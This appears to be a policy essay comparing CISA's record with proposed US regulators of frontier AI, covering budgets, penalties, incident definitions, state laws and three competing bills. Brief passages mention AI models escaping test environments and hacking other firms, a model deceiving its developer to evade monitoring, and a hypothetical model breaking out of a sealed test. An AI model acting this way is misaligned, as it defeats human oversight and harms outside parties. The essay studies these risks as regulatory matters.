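CISA expects its reporting rule to cover more than 300,000 organisations. Its whole budget, divided among 300,000, would be about $8,700 for each. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, said that a July 2026 AI bill he co-sponsored would apply only to a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). If there were five such developers, CAISI could spend $2 million on each. An AI regulator therefore need not be large, and its staff could know every company well. But if one of the five refused to cooperate, the regulator would be unable to see a fifth of the industry.

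The companies' incentives differ even more. A hospital hit by ransomware has good reason to accept help, but an AI developer may profit from releasing a model early while other people bear most of the danger. Suppose an accident with a model would cause $1 trillion of damage and its developer is worth $400 billion. Bankruptcy limits what the developer can lose, so it would bear at most 40 percent of the harm even if the courts held it fully liable. When operators underspend on security, it is usually because much of the loss falls on strangers, and this reason is stronger for AI developers.

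The two agencies also differ in how much they know compared with the organizations they work with. CISA hears from many victims and can see patterns that no single victim can. CAISI usually knows less about a model than the people who built it. But government has knowledge that developers lack, especially secret information about weapons and foreign hackers. A tester who knows which step in building a weapon is hardest can judge whether a model's answer matters. This knowledge is a good reason to have a government tester, but it covers only some of the risks.

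Because of these differences, CISA's experience is a poor guide to what would make companies cooperate with AI safety agencies. Its experience of political control is still a good guide, because the same president and Congress are involved.

### The case for a light touch

One argument against binding rules for AI developers is that rules are slow to write. CISA has spent more than four years on a rule about reporting incidents, and developers now replace their models within months. A tester not bound by formal rules can drop an outdated test in an afternoon. This argument is stronger than the one Trump made in September 2026, when he backed "tremendous self-regulation" and pointed to the Justice Department and the FBI as bodies that could deal with wrongdoing, according to IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). His argument is weak on its own because prosecutors mostly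 act after the harm has happened.

The science of AI safety is also unfinished. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the main requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules, including risk evaluations and outside audits, relied on methods that do not yet exist. A regulator that had to enforce a standard now might enforce a bad one, and companies would then train their models to pass it.

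An agency that can't punish companies may also learn more from them. A developer's engineers will probably speak more freely about a failed safeguard to an agency that can't fine the developer for it. The Federation of American Scientists credits CAISI with rigorous evaluations and strong credibility with industry, despite its limited funding. CISA's leaders used to say much the same about their own agency.

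All this supports having an agency with few powers, but not relying on it alone. Such an agency works while the developer agrees with the testers. If they disagree when a rival's launch is a week away, the testers can only repeat their objections. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that safety claims still rest on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they choose. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, made the same objection more bluntly in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026): "No industry gets to police itself". She noted that companies' models had already escaped from test environments and hacked other firms.

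The administration has moved somewhat away from pure self-regulation. Mollenkamp reported that Trump signed an order around the start of June setting up voluntary federal reviews of new models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by December the White House had given leading developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. In November, ABC News found that the administration had not explained how it would check whether companies kept an earlier voluntary safety pact.

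One way to keep the advantages of both approaches is to separate testing from enforcement. The testers could keep changing their methods and talking frankly to engineers, while another office decided whether a result justified an order. The separation would be imperfect, because developers would know that a bad result might reach the enforcement office.

### A statute is worth having if it contains duties

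CISA lost a third of its staff despite having a founding statute, so a law that only establishes CAISI would not protect it from similar cuts. But a statute does offer some protection, since CISA has survived and the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was based only on an executive order, has not. The British institute is evidence that a body can do well without a statute, at least while ministers support it.

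The statute's requirements matter more. If the law had required CAISI to publish a summary of each evaluation within 60 days of a model's release, its silence in 2026 would have broken the law. A congressional committee could have pointed to the violation, and a court could perhaps have ordered CAISI to comply. But some developers might offer less access if they knew the results would become public, and a full report on a model's hacking skills could help hackers. Leaving the dangerous details out of the summary would solve most of the second problem but not the first.

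### Orders and fines

Federal agencies face no penalty for disobeying CISA's directives and often miss the deadlines, but they still fix the security flaws CISA lists faster than organisations that are free to ignore the list. An order therefore probably has some effect even without a penalty, and a penalty matters most when obeying is expensive.

Obeying a safety agency could be very expensive for an AI developer. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, introduced by Obernolte and Trahan, would set a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). One violation lasting a year would cost at most $365 million, which is more than a fifth of annual revenue for a company at the threshold of the bill's top tier, $5 billion of revenue over three years. For a company earning $50 billion a year, it is less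 than 1 percent of revenue, and a few months' lead over a rival might be worth more than the penalty.

The bill set harsher penalties for violating emergency orders. PolicyRisk, which summarises legislation, lists civil penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, and up to ten years in prison for people who wilfully disobey. Provisional orders could lapse after about 45 days. Final orders would generally last up to 90 days and could be renewed. A rich company can't budget for prison sentences. The weak point is issuing the order, because the Commerce Secretary would need good evidence of danger, and someone would have to have tested the model to provide it.

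### Protecting what developers hand over

The 2015 information-sharing law has lapsed twice, and companies that already shared threat information mostly kept doing so. AI developers resemble those companies. They have plenty of lawyers and can write confidentiality terms into an agreement, so a gap in general legal protection would probably deter them less than it deters a regional hospital. The June draft would still have extended the law through fiscal year 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). The extension would have helped the operators who receive warnings about AI-assisted attacks.

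The more relevant warning is that some election officials stopped confiding in CISA because they feared its political superiors. A developer that lets CAISI examine an unreleased model may have a similar fear if CAISI's staff report to the White House, where a competitor's chief executive may be a frequent guest. A law could limit who sees test results and forbid officials to use them for anything but safety.

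Legal protection for AI developers' reports should not go as far as the protection Congress gave victims of cyberattacks in CIRCIA. That law stops regulators from punishing a company solely on the basis of its own report, which is reasonable when the company is the victim of a crime. But if a developer reported that it had released a model it knew to be dangerous, the same rule would stop regulators from punishing it on the basis of that report alone. Congress could protect trade secrets and promptly filed accident reports while still letting courts consider what the developer did before the accident.

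### Definitions before deadlines

CIRCIA left CISA to decide who had to report and what counted as an incident, and arguments over those questions helped delay the rule. This suggests that legislators writing a reporting law for AI should settle as much as possible in the statute.

The July text of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) did this. It defined a catastrophic risk as one of contributing materially, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage. The incident also had to be of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight. Developers would have to report a "critical safety incident", which could mean any of four things:

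- someone stealing, altering or gaining unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves;
- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of the model;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The list closely follows California's 2025 law but is broader, because that law counted stolen model weights and loss of control only if someone died or was injured.

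Even this leaves room for dispute, because the bill's definitions do not explain "loss of control". Suppose a developer tests a model's hacking skills in what it believes is a sealed environment, and the model gets into another company's network. Lawyers could disagree about whether that is loss of control, since nobody intended it but the staff could have switched the model off at any moment. Such cases have already occurred, so Congress could specify now whether they count.

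Early definitions can also go out of date. The bill covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and let the regulator raise this threshold but not lower it. Suppose a model takes 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train this year, and better methods halve the computing needed by next year. An equally capable model would then take 0.75 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and fall below the threshold. The bill required the regulator to consider gains in efficiency, but these are a reason to lower the threshold. Congress would do better to set the definition of an incident in law and let the regulator raise or lower the threshold.

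The deadlines in the July bill were also ambitious. The regulator would have had 180 days to write its main rules. Congress gave CISA 42 months, and CISA missed that deadline. The work should go faster with only a handful of companies to consult, but the regulator would first have to find an office and hire people.

### Models, speech and politics

CISA's work on false claims gave its opponents a reason to distrust the rest of the agency. The British government seems to have drawn a similar lesson when it told its AI institute to stay out of speech issues. But avoiding speech issues removes only one motive for attacking an agency. CAISI, the institute's US counterpart, never asked a platform to remove a post, yet it has lost its leaders and its public voice.

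An AI tester also can't avoid speech entirely, because most models produce text. In a September 2025 evaluation, CAISI measured how often models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese government. Hardly any American politician would object to that. A later administration could use the same method to count how often an American model repeats claims the president dislikes, and the company's users would have good reason to call that censorship.

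A workable rule would let an AI safety agency test whether a model gives someone a dangerous ability, such as hacking into a hospital's computers, but bar the agency from grading the model's opinions. Persuasion is hard to classify under this rule. A model that can persuade thousands of people to hand over their savings is dangerous whatever its politics, so the agency could measure how persuasive it is on politically neutral subjects.

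### More than one home, and the state laws

When CISA stopped paying for the election information centre, small counties had no equally cheap alternative. AI testing has more providers, including CAISI, the British institute and private evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. However, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, notes that the private evaluators depend on whatever access they can negotiate.

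Using several testers provides less protection than it appears to if they all depend on the same access. If each of three testers had a 20 percent chance of missing a dangerous ability, and their mistakes were independent, all three would miss it only 0.8 percent of the time. But if the developer gave them all the same weakened version of the model, they would probably all miss it. Spreading the work also spreads scarce experts more thinly, and the White House cited duplication as a reason to cut CISA. The functions most worth duplicating are those that need few staff, such as receiving incident reports.

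California, New York and Illinois have already passed laws on AI transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. A president can't dismiss the state officials who enforce these laws. California gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, and New York will require a report within 72 hours once its law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large developers starting in 2028, and the law firm Morrison Foerster described its law as the first in any state to do so.

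States are only a partial backstop. A state attorney general can fine a company for hiding an incident, but has no access to classified intelligence about weapons and employs few people who could test a model. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that California's law matters beyond the state because other governments will copy or avoid the choices California makes in implementing it.

Congress could also remove the backstop that state laws provide. The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thought it was the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but judged it harmful on balance because it overrode state laws. CISA's record supports his judgment. If Congress had replaced the state laws with a single federal office, one round of resignation offers could have emptied the only office in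 the country enforcing rules on AI development.

### The three bills before Congress

By 4 December 2026 three major proposals were competing. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act in the Senate on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Jacobs, Don Beyer of Virginia and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, had published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Hashim and colleagues compared the three and found that all would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws.

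| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would examine models or developers | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards |
| What government could block | Models judged dangerous | Any advanced model without approval | Unacceptably dangerous releases; growth in capabilities beyond set limits |
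| CISA weakness most at risk of recurring | An office with duties and no money | Dependence on staff to process requests | A long wait before most powers begin |

All three would put the regulator under a cabinet secretary whom the president can dismiss, as CISA is. After the Supreme Court's ruling in *Slaughter*, Congress could hardly make a body with such powers independent of the president. Political abuse would be a greater danger than at CISA because the regulator would have more power. An official who could block a model could do so because its developer had annoyed the White House, or could approve a friend's model without proper review. Written reasons, a quick appeal to a court and a published list of decisions would make such abuse harder to hide, though they would not prevent it.

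The July FRONTIER Act came closest to repeating CISA's founding in 2018, when Congress created the agency without giving it additional money. CISA at least inherited a working directorate, whereas the July bill created its regulator, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, in one line of the definitions. The LessWrong critique points out that the bill provided no appropriation, no special hiring powers and very little authority to charge fees. The June draft had given the job to CAISI and allowed it to pay experts above the normal government scale. It also authorised $100 million a year, but Congress would still have had to appropriate the money annually.

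The critique also calls it strange that the Commerce Secretary could appoint the Under Secretary without the Senate's approval. CISA's experience suggests an advantage to this arrangement, since the agency has waited almost two years for the Senate to confirm a director. But CAISI's head doesn't need confirmation either, and that post is also vacant. A better rule would name a career deputy to take over automatically, with full powers, when the top post is vacant.

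Fees on AI developers could make an agency less dependent on yearly budget votes. Five developers paying $20 million each would cover a $100 million budget. The July bill's top tier starts at $10 billion of AI spending over three years, and $20 million is about 0.6 percent of the yearly average. Fees would also make the regulator depend on the companies it regulates, so the law should set the fees by formula rather than by negotiation.

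FRONTIER and MONITOR would rely on private verifiers, which protects the testing from a purge of federal staff. According to the same Washington Examiner article, a market for verification would also draw investment into a science that barely exists. The July bill required verifiers to show they were independent of the AI industry and required GAO to report on this every year. But a company that chooses its own verifier will be tempted to choose a lenient one. The regulator would need enough experts of its own to notice, so the bill would reduce but not eliminate the need for government staff.

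*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies, but the SAFE AI Act is the bill that would put government evaluators there. The evaluators would not have to wait for an invitation, which would avoid CISA's most basic weakness. But twenty evaluators at each of five companies would cost $20 million a year at $200,000 each, twice what CAISI now receives, and the companies would try to hire away the best of them.

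The SAFE AI Act would also give CAISI the power to limit how fast a developer's models improve and to require meaningful human oversight of the work. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. No voluntary tester has a similar power. Most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to begin, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. During those months, the Secretary would hold the bill's strongest power without evaluators to advise on when to use it. Congress could shorten the gap by funding CAISI to start hiring on the day the law passed.

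MONITOR has an advantage that CISA never had, because developers who need approval before they can sell a model will complain when the approving office loses its staff, as drug companies would if the government cut the people who review medicines. Whether this protects the public depends on what happens to unanswered applications. If developers must wait for an answer, a 76-day shutdown like the one that hit DHS in 2026 would halt every launch, and the companies would press Congress to end it. If unanswered applications are approved automatically, a president could abolish the licensing system by letting the office lose its staff.
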